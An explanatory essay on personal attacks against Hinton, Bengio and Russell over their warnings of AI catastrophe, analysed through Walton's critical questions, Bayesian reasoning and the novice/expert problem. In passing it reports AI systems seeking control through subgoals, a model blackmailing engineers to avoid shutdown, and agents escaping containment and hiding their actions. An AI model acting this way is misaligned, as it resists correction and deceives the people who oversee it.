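# Attacks on the credibility of senior scientists who warn of AI catastrophe

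## The scientists, their warnings and their critics

Since 2023, several of the most senior scientists in artificial intelligence have warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Critics have disputed the warnings on technical grounds. They have also questioned the scientists' credibility based on their expertise, their past forecasts, their age and what they stand to gain. These are ad hominem arguments, which answer a claim by pointing to something about the person who makes it. Some are fair and others are smears, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of who the three men are and what they have said.

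### Three careers

Hinton, born in England, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. He is known partly for his work on back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each connection contributed to a network's error on an example, then changes each one slightly to reduce the error. In 2012 he and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in pictures. Google later paid $44 million for the company he had started based on this work, as Confino recounts in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (2024). Hinton worked at Google for the next ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and the French computer scientist Yann LeCun. In October 2024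 he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with the American scientist John Hopfield.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal who began research in 1986. His work on attention, a technique by which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another, contributed to the transformer, the design used by ChatGPT and its rivals. He is the only one of the three who shared the Turing Award who never took a job with a technology giant, as O'Brien noted in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (2023).

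Russell's standing comes from his research, textbook and teaching, not from building the networks behind today's chatbots. The World Economic Forum's profile *Stuart Russell* lists his research areas as machine learning, probabilistic reasoning, planning and decision-making. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities teach from, according to Bomke's *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (2026). Russell has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for 40 years and founded its Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which studies how to keep AI systems under human control.

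### When each began to warn

Russell began warning about AI years before the other two. In May 2014 he published a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They argued that its effects depend on who controls it in the short term, and on whether anyone can control it in the long term. They also complained that hardly anybody outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Russell followed the article with a book, *Human Compatible*, in 2019.

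Bengio read Russell's book before publication and was not much moved. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay, he explains that he followed Russell's reasoning intellectually but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his research. His public worries at the time were about discrimination, jobs and autonomous weapons. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

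On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's copy records 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio and Russell signed, as The Decoder reported, as did Elon Musk. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not sign.

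Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. He said he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were weaker than brains. He was unsettled that many copies of one model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns, whereas a person who understands quantum mechanics needs years to teach it to someone else. Bengio puts the rate of human speech at about 39 bits per second and says computers exchange information many orders of magnitude faster.

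Later that month all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

### What they say could happen

Hinton's central argument concerns subgoals, the intermediate steps that help a system reach its goal. Having more control helps with nearly any goal, so a capable system may try to gain control although nobody asked it to. If it is much cleverer than people, it can do so by persuading them. Hinton was still making this argument in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his remark that a system might derive subgoals that lead it to want people gone, even with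 no malicious person involved. Hinton puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity within a few decades at between 10% and 20%, but says he is pointing to a serious risk, not predicting a particular event.

His proposed remedies have changed more than his view of the danger. In 2023 he thought that stopping AI development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete. By August 2025 he wanted companies to give their systems something like maternal instincts. That October he, Bengio, Russell and more than 700 others signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI that outsmarts humans, until it is reliably safe and has public support (The Jakarta Post, *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). A year later he and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who asked for an international body to set containment standards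 for AI models that can hack. In November 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, 2026).

Bengio puts more emphasis on human wrongdoing. When he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, he warned of catastrophic misuse, such as by terrorists, and the concentration of power, as well as loss of control. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* draws on recent events in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide it. He asked governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines and aircraft, to require liability insurance, and to make developers show independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before deploying it. He also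 said that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He now runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

In a 2026 podcast that Gardels describes in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell warned of a "loss-of-control transition", the point at which a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want. He thinks the outcomes after that point could range from attacks on infrastructure to extinction. An earlier threshold, which is harder to notice, comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell said that most of the people he talks to think this has already happened.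 He does not treat disaster as inevitable, and said that people might coexist with such systems indefinitely and flourish if designers build safety in from the start.

Russell wants AI regulated like nuclear power, with developers required to show before release that the risk of losing control is below a set limit. People might tolerate an extinction risk of one in 100 million, about the same as the risk from an asteroid, but some AI executives concede a risk nearer one in ten. That is ten million times higher, according to a calculation Koch relays in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. Russell said in an interview in New Delhi that he believes the chief executives themselves would like to stop but cannot do so alone, because their investors would fire them (*AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

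### Why their standing matters

The *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction warning published in May 2023, tells readers what its signatories believe but gives no argument for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's page for the statement, the aim was to make it widely known how many experts take the severe risks seriously. The signatures work as testimony, which others take as evidence that the risks are real. Most legislators and voters cannot assess a claim about subgoals in neural networks themselves, so they have to judge it partly by who is making it. That gives anyone who wants to weaken the warning a reason to attack the credibility of the scientists who signed it.

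Hinton and Bengio are awkward targets because they helped to build what they now warn about, and both have expressed regret over it. They came to the subject through computer science rather than effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists worried about AI before most academics did, and the movement has become a large funder of AI safety work. Critics who see concern about AI risk as a belief specific to that movement therefore have to explain why three scientists with long careers outside it reached a similar view.

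The separation is not complete. Russell was on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by 2014 (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014), and Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with effective altruism, helped fund the launch of his Berkeley centre in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, also signed the extinction statement. Russell had published his warning two years before the grant, so the money cannot explain why he first gave it, though a critic may still ask what effect it has had since.

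Scientists' standing alone does not settle whether their warnings are right. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep neural networks, and he thinks the danger is much smaller than they do.

### Four groups of critics

LeCun is the most prominent critic among fellow AI scientists. In a 2025 interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton argued directly against LeCun's optimism, citing a model that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Scientists in this group have their own research programmes and reputations at stake. LeCun has long held that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach.

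Executives and investors have both money and freedom from regulation at stake. The plainest example is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models. In September 2026 he said of Hinton: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) includes the remark and Hinton's answer. But people with a financial interest in AI do not all take the same side. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complained in 2023 of fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what AI systems can do, yet Hinton is one of his investors. The heads of the largest AI laboratories issue extinction warnings themselves, which has created a problem for the scientists. Bengio told the Security Council that many people suspect those warnings are a marketing stunt, and he felt obliged to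 answer that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

A third group studies the harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, hate speech and pornographic images of women made without their consent. These researchers compete with those who warn of extinction for the attention of lawmakers and the press. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said in 2023 that Hinton was "skipping over" these harms to worry about something farther off. She was also upset that he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially when the company pushed out her colleague Timnit Gebru in 2020. Google forced Mitchell out in the aftermath.

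Politicians and officials are held responsible for economic growth and for their country's position against its rivals, and those who have promised light regulation have that policy to defend. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to serve themselves, for example by keeping competitors out. He was accusing a company, not any of the three scientists. The accusation does not easily fit Bengio, who has since urged the staff of the leading AI companies to resign, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). Some politicians support the warnings, including the US congressman Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement.

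### Disputing the argument, questioning the speaker, smearing the speaker

In mid-2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a sceptic about language models, disputed Hinton's claim to a New York audience that AI companies are creating beings. Marcus replied that they are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings, and that a system can produce the words a person would use without having anything like a person's inner states. This is a good example of disputing an argument, because whether Marcus is right does not depend on anything about Hinton. Lichtenberg, who reported the exchange in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), thinks that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That seems too quick, since the argument about subgoals requires only that a system pursue goals competently, whether or not it feels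 anything. Marcus also criticised Hinton personally, in a headline saying that the Pope appears to understand AI better than Hinton does.

A challenge to a speaker's credibility is fair if it raises something true, or at least checkable, that should change how much weight listeners give the speaker's word. Mitchell's question about Hinton's silence at Google is fair because he worked there and had influence, and his conduct bears on how far to trust his sense of which harms are urgent. It has much less bearing on whether a future system could escape control. It is also fair to raise Hinton's stake in Cohere, although the stake gives him a reason to play down the dangers. Huang's remark is partly fair. A forecaster's record is a proper subject, but one good prediction is enough to refute the word "all". According to Constantin, Hinton replied that agents slipping out of control and communicating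 with one another had sounded like fiction not long ago, and that all of this has since come true.

A smear says something false, unsupported or irrelevant about a person so that others will stop listening. The scientists can do this too. In the interview in which he answered Huang, Hinton called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said that the president's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood almost nothing about AI. Hinton gave a reason for the remark about superintelligence, but "senile" is a medical diagnosis and he is not Trump's doctor.

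Attacks on the scientists also differ in what they allege. A competence charge is that the speaker lacks the knowledge or forecasting record to judge the matter. Huang made one. A motive charge, such as the one Sacks made against Anthropic, is that the speaker warns because of guilt, age, vanity, money or some other interest, and not because of evidence. A membership charge is that the speaker's views come from belonging to a group, such as a cult or an ideological movement. Critics often make this charge against effective altruists. Any of the three can be fair or a smear, depending on whether it is true and how much the listener was relying on the speaker's word.

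## When an attack on an expert bears on the expert's claim

A senator who concludes that AI could end humanity because Geoffrey Hinton says so is relying on an argument from expert opinion. Its premises are that the speaker is an expert in the field the claim belongs to and that the speaker asserts the claim. Its conclusion is that the claim is true. Logic textbooks traditionally listed this appeal to authority as a fallacy. In *On a Razor's Edge*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2014) argues that this was too harsh, because people have to rely on scientists and doctors. He calls the argument defeasible, which means that it is reasonable to accept what an expert says until there is a reason not to. He also thinks that lay people question experts too little, since an expert's status can make any challenge look presumptuous.

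### Walton's six questions

Walton lists six critical questions for testing an argument from expert opinion. If someone raises one of them and nobody can answer it, the argument stops supporting its conclusion. Each good answer makes the argument stronger. The table matches the questions to the charges critics make against the scientists.

| Question | What it means for a scientist who warns of catastrophe | Charges that raise it |
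|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is the scientist as an expert? | Poor forecasting record; decline with age |
| Field | Does the claim belong to the scientist's own field? | Computer scientists are not experts on extinction, economics or politics |
| Opinion | What did the scientist assert, and does the claim follow from it? | The scientist's probability estimates conflict |
| Trustworthiness | Is the scientist personally reliable? | Guilt, vanity, money or hype; membership of a movement |
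| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Yann LeCun and others disagree; those who agree all belong to one group |
| Backup evidence | Does the scientist have evidence? | The probabilities are guesses |

Some charges belong under more than one question. A critic who brings up Hinton's age may mean that his judgement has declined, which concerns his expertise, or that an old man regrets his life's work, which concerns his motives. The two claims need different evidence. The charge that an expert belongs to a movement concerns trustworthiness when the critic means that the movement has biased that expert, and consistency when the critic means that many experts agree only because they belong to the same movement.

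Walton's consistency question is about agreement between experts, so it does not cover a scientist who gives different figures on different occasions for p(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The opinion question applies there, because listeners need to know which figure the scientist is asserting. It also applies when people exaggerate the warnings. For example, the 2023 statement calls the risk of extinction a global priority, which is different from calling extinction likely.

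Walton had trouble deciding who should have to produce evidence. In 2001 his later co-author Chris Reed asked him whether the critical questions could appear as statements on a diagram of an argument. Walton replied that he couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, while others need evidence to defeat it. He and Thomas Gordon later assigned the burden of proof separately for each question. This matters for personal attacks because anyone can make an insinuation without evidence. It is fair to ask Yoshua Bengio for his evidence and to withhold belief until he gives it. But if merely asking "Is he honest?" could defeat his testimony, the same question could defeat anyone's, so a critic who doubts a scientist's honesty should have to give a reason.

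Scientists in other fields face similar charges. In *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science*, Grimes, Brennan and O'Connor (2020) surveyed 101 people who explain medical science to the public and sorted the hostile tactics they had encountered. Attempts to discredit a speaker fell into three types: questioning the speaker's qualifications, alleging vested interests and asserting a conspiracy. These resemble the competence, motive and membership charges. Grimes and his co-authors observe that people who question a speaker's qualifications typically do not apply the same scepticism to claims they like, so checking whether a critic does is a simple test of good faith. However, their study concentrates on subjects such as vaccination, where the scientific consensus is overwhelming and they can treat most of the attacks as baseless. Experts on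 AI disagree about catastrophe, so the same charges need checking one at a time.

### Abusive, circumstantial and "you too" attacks

Textbooks usually divide ad hominem arguments into three forms and call all of them fallacies. An abusive attack points to a fault of character or intellect. A circumstantial attack attributes the speaker's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. A "you too" attack answers a criticism by saying that the critic has done the same thing.

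In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock argues that no kind of ad hominem argument is a fallacy. He takes a fallacy to be a common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive. Inferring that a claim is false because the person making it is wicked would be a mistake, but Hitchcock thinks attackers hardly ever reason so crudely. He goes through examples to see what they do instead.

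Hitchcock discusses the French actress Brigitte Bardot, who called in 2006 for an end to Canada's seal hunt. An official of the Fur Council of Canada wrote to a newspaper that French courts had repeatedly found her guilty of inciting hatred, and asked whether she was the right person to teach Canadians about compassion. Hitchcock considers this a relevant and fair challenge to her standing, since the press had reported no arguments from her and covered her mainly because she was famous. The *Statement on AI Risk* gives no argument either, so critics are entitled to ask how much weight its signatures deserve. That response is harder to justify against Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which sets out his reasons at book length.

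Abuse can also be a diversion. In 1970 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told parliament that a government jet would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member who had bought the plane for the government, said that it could make the flight with proper stops. Trudeau answered that it wouldn't need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank, implying that Hees drank, which has no bearing on the jet's range. Hitchcock finds such remarks objectionable but does not count them as fallacies, because Trudeau was joking, not reasoning.

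Hitchcock's best example of a circumstantial attack comes from a climate scientist, Howard Barker, who showed an audience a slide with the claim that people with much to lose were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark works as a warning to examine an opponent's arguments very carefully, and Barker agreed that this was his point. The remark is legitimate as a warning, but it would be a mistake to treat it as proof that the critics were wrong. Woods takes a similar view of all three forms in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*. He thinks they raise doubt about a speaker's good faith, and that acting on this doubt is no error if the conclusion stays provisional. Jensen Huang's dismissal of Hinton, "Enough predictions", does not meet this condition, because it is an instruction to stop listening to Hinton whatever he says next.

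Richard Whately's 1826 logic textbook gives a classic example of the "you too" attack. A sportsman accused of barbarity for killing hares asks his accusers why they eat meat. His reply doesn't prove that hunting is right, but his accusers must now explain why killing for food is different. Hinton is open to the same challenge, because he helped build the technology and spent a decade at Google before warning about it. He answers that he changed his mind in 2023. A poor answer would make Hinton look inconsistent, but it wouldn't change how dangerous AI is.

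Hitchcock reads attackers generously and defines a fallacy strictly, but a diversion can mislead an audience as badly as a mistake in reasoning. Walton was less lenient. According to Scientific American, he held that attacks on character are usually fallacious, though legitimate when the person's character is related to the point at issue. Aberdein holds that a personal attack may be legitimate when it exposes a vice in the way someone argues. If Hinton habitually ignored objections, for instance, a critic could properly say so. These philosophers disagree mostly about how often attacks go wrong and what to call it when they do, but they all allow that some attacks on a speaker are relevant. The remaining question is how much difference a relevant attack should make.

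### What an attack does to the probability

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, answer this with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

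The evidence here is an expert's warning. The prior odds describe a listener's belief in the claim before the warning, and the posterior odds describe that belief afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks a certain expert would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real, since he might miss it or keep quiet, and with probability 0.2 if it is not, since he might be mistaken. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so his warning raises her odds to 3 to 19, a probability of 13.6%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 50, and the expert warns in 30 of those. He also warns in 190 of the 950 where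 it is not real, so 30 of his 220 warnings are correct.

Suppose a critic then persuades her that the expert enjoys publicity. She decides that he would warn with probability 0.4 even if there were no danger, so false alarms rise from 190 to 380. The ratio falls to 1.5 and her belief to 7.3%. If the critic convinces her that the expert would have warned with probability 0.6 whether or not there was danger, the ratio is 1, so the warning is not evidence of danger and her belief returns to 5%.

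An attack that only makes the warning less informative cannot take her below 5%. She would go below 5% only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning that the expert was more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a known liar, whose statements make the opposite more credible. But a critic who says that Hinton warns out of guilt is saying that he would warn whether or not the danger was real. If that is true, his warning is uninformative, but this gives no reason to think AI is safe.

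A discredited warning is therefore different from reassurance, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. On the original numbers, the expert stays silent with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. If he had looked into the matter and chosen not to warn, the listener's belief in the danger should have fallen to 2.6%.

Walton explains the same distinction with an example from the philosopher John Pollock. An object that looks red is probably red. If an observer learns that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though it may still be. Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. In these terms, a successful personal attack undercuts a warning, but a critic needs evidence about AI to rebut it.

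Facts about a speaker's interests can also make a warning stronger evidence. A critic who cites financial interests therefore has to count those that discourage a warning as well as those that encourage it. Hinton's stake in Cohere, for example, gives him some reason to keep quiet. Suppose a stake like this lowers the probability that the expert in the example would warn from 0.6 to 0.5 if the danger is real, and from 0.2 to 0.1 if it is not. The ratio then rises from 3 to 5, and after hearing the warning, the listener should put the probability of danger at about 21%.

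None of this affects an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Hinton's point that more control helps with nearly any goal is as good or bad as it would be if a stranger had made it. But an attack can weaken an argument indirectly if listeners have accepted some of its premises on the speaker's word. Hahn and colleagues show that a partly reliable source can change belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports, because the report may be wrong. When Bengio tells the Security Council that AI agents have escaped their containment, his honesty matters to listeners only until they have seen the records.

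People seem to reason roughly in this way, at least in calm conditions. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues in which one person tried to convince another, for example that a drug was safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and the source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students found the argument more convincing when the evidence was stronger or the source was better, and the two together had an extra effect, as the theory predicts. A later study, *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), again found ratings broadly in line with a Bayesian model. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) found that people also respond to the relevant probabilities when someone attacks an idea by associating it with Hitler.

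Participants have little at stake when they judge such made-up arguments, and people may respond differently to a public quarrel about famous scientists. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise it as irrelevant.

### Can lay people do anything but judge the speaker?

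Most legislators and voters cannot assess the technical arguments, so it may seem that they can only judge the speakers, and that personal criticism is therefore necessary.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is the standard treatment of this difficulty. He imagines a novice who has no opinion in a field, or none she trusts, and must choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

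Goldman thinks that novices can still make some use of the arguments. Some statements in an expert's case are esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true, and others are exoteric, meaning that outsiders can check them. Even when most are esoteric, a novice can watch the debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, this is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that polish and speed are poor signs, because a coached speaker can have both.

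The other evidence does little to separate Hinton from LeCun, who have similar credentials and both have financial interests in AI companies. Goldman takes such interests seriously, and cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But he thinks interests help a novice choose between two experts only when one expert's interest is noticeably greater than the other's.

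Counting the experts on each side is not straightforward either. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would have been just as likely to agree with a false claim, as a guru's followers would. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because a statement that only experts can judge now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such things right must have some special knowledge. This method cannot settle a claim about extinction, since nobody would be alive to confirm it, but it can test the scientists' smaller forecasts,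 such as whether AI agents will evade their developers' controls.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that Goldman's project fails because judging whether funding has corrupted a researcher, or whether scientists agree for good reasons, takes much of the expertise that the novice lacks. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgements outside their own field. Those judgements are unreliable, and Levy argues that a novice's choice between competing experts is just as unreliable. He draws many of his examples from disputes over climate change, where contrarians can offer fluent debaters and distinguished credentials, accuse climate scientists of groupthink, and point out that those scientists depend on grants. Levy says that people on both sides already use Goldman's tests, but they use them to extend trust from institutions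 they believe in to new people and claims. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will therefore go wrong even if they apply the tests conscientiously.

Levy is persuasive about long disputes in which one side works hard to imitate expertise. His advice to trust well is less useful for AI, because no scientific body has a settled verdict on catastrophe that a newcomer could start by trusting. She is better off dividing the argument, as Goldman suggests. She can assess for herself whether control would help a system reach almost any goal, but she depends on experts to judge how likely current training methods are to produce systems that pursue goals in that way, so she has good reason to ask about their competence and motives. The objection therefore justifies some personal criticism, but not as a substitute for assessing the parts of the argument that she can follow.

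Levy's doubts also apply to the critics. If a novice can't easily tell whether an expert is biased, she can't easily tell whether an accusation of bias is correct. The accusation is also testimony, often from someone with his own interests, such as Huang's in selling chips. Suppose the listener in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that the critic was right to call the expert a publicity-seeker. She should then put the probability of a false alarm at 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so her belief should fall from 13.6% to 9.5%. It would fall to 7.3% if she were sure the critic was right.

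## The charge that the scientists speak outside their expertise

Some critics accept that Hinton, Bengio and Russell are eminent computer scientists but deny that this qualifies them to say what AI will do to the world. One argument is that building AI doesn't teach anyone about biology, security or work. Yann LeCun has said nearly the opposite, that the people who fear advanced AI are rarely the people who build it. Other critics think the scientists are naive about economics and government, or that their politics influences their warnings.

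### Knowing the machine and knowing the world

Bryan Cantrill's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) makes the first complaint most fully. Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, wrote the essay that September after listening to the interview in which Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's predictions. He thought Huang had missed the better objection, that Hinton's claims "far exceed the range of his domain expertise".

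Cantrill argues that a catastrophe nearly always involves a long chain of causes running through several fields, so someone can understand one link without understanding the whole chain. The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialists from many fields to investigate an accident, because a failure in one system can set off failures in others. He wants the same for AI. He says someone who fears that AI will attack computer networks should talk to security experts, and someone who fears a new pathogen should talk to people who study how viruses are made. He complains that interviewers treat expertise in AI as if it covered all these fields.

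This charge raises Walton's question of whether a claim belongs to the expert's own field, which is a sound question for listeners to ask. It also applies to Cantrill, who is not a virologist. To his credit, he refers readers to specialists when he says that fears about AI-made pathogens are misplaced.

The Canadian technology writer Paris Marx made a related case in the *Toronto Star* after Hinton won the Nobel Prize in 2024, and reprinted it in the newsletter Disconnect. Marx begins with ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. The program understood nothing, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Researchers now call attributing human traits to programs the "ELIZA effect", and Marx reports that many of them think Hinton has fallen for it. Marx also quotes the linguist Emily Bender,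 who said that people like Hinton would rather look at an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than at their own part in present harms. Marx concludes that Hinton's success in advancing AI is no reason to ask him about its consequences for society.

The article contains two different objections. Whether a chatbot understands anything is a question about neural networks, so on that point Marx is disputing Hinton within Hinton's own field. Marx says that Hinton infers the machines' abilities from their resemblance to brains. But Hinton was alarmed in 2023 by a way they differ from brains, which is that many copies of a model can share what each one learns, and the ELIZA effect has no bearing on that argument.

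Marx's other objection is better. Hinton has no special knowledge of discrimination or of how employers treat workers, and people who study those things do. When CNN asked him in May 2023 about such harms, he said they "weren't as existentially serious". That ranking depends both on how likely the existential harm is, which is partly a question about AI, and on how bad the present harms are, which he had not studied.

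### What the RAND study did

Cantrill recommends *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, as a model of how to investigate the danger properly. RAND is the American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the cold war. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

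The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They consulted 11 RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and too widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would also leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. They could not say whether this was likely and would not rule it out.

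The climate scenario came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls the mass production of such gases "a true extinction threat", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

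Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to achieve and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could cause it. Cantrill presents the study as a sober alternative to the "apocalyptic forecasts" of AI companies. The study is sober, but the researchers began as sceptics trying to rule out extinction by AI and ended by conceding that it was possible.

The team also left out the part of the chain that the AI scientists know best. It chose not to consult AI experts because it wanted to avoid predicting what AI would be able to do. Instead, it worked out what an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep running after people had gone. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that it is plausible that someone could create an AI with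 all four, perhaps without meaning to. Judging how plausible this is requires expertise in AI systems, not virology.

The study's standard is also stricter than the scientists' warning. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity would not meet it. The team also did not study a system that first gained control of institutions by persuasion, the route Hinton emphasises. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone to rule, and a system that had already taken control would not have to act quickly.

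### "Rarely the people who actually build AI models"

In 2023 LeCun called those who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". He also said it was a "simple fact" that the people terrified of artificial general intelligence "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". The pseudonymous writer jai collected these remarks and replied by naming Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton had just left Google, saying it was not clear to him that anyone could solve the problem of control. Bengio had just published an essay on how AI systems that endanger humanity might arise.

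Two counterexamples, even the most awkward ones available, do not refute a claim that something is rare, so jai also cites the companies that build the largest models. OpenAI had written that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, and that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Anthropic had said that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anywhere from very easy to impossible. Critics may suspect these companies of exaggerating for commercial reasons, but LeCun's claim was about who is afraid, and these companies do build AI models.

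The claim is stronger against Russell, but his work on planning and decision-making is more relevant to controlling AI than expertise in image recognition is.

LeCun's argument also conflicts with the one Cantrill and Marx make, so a critic can consistently use either but not both. Hinton and Bengio have special insight into AI's dangers if building AI provides it, and if it doesn't, LeCun's reassurance deserves as little deference as their warnings.

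### "I'm not a policy guy"

Hinton conceded much of the charge that he was naive about policy. When the *Guardian* asked him for concrete advice in May 2023, days after he left Google, he said, "I'm not a policy guy." He wished he could offer something as simple as telling people to stop burning carbon, but he saw no such solution. In the same interview he called himself a socialist and said that private ownership of the media and of the "means of computation" was not good.

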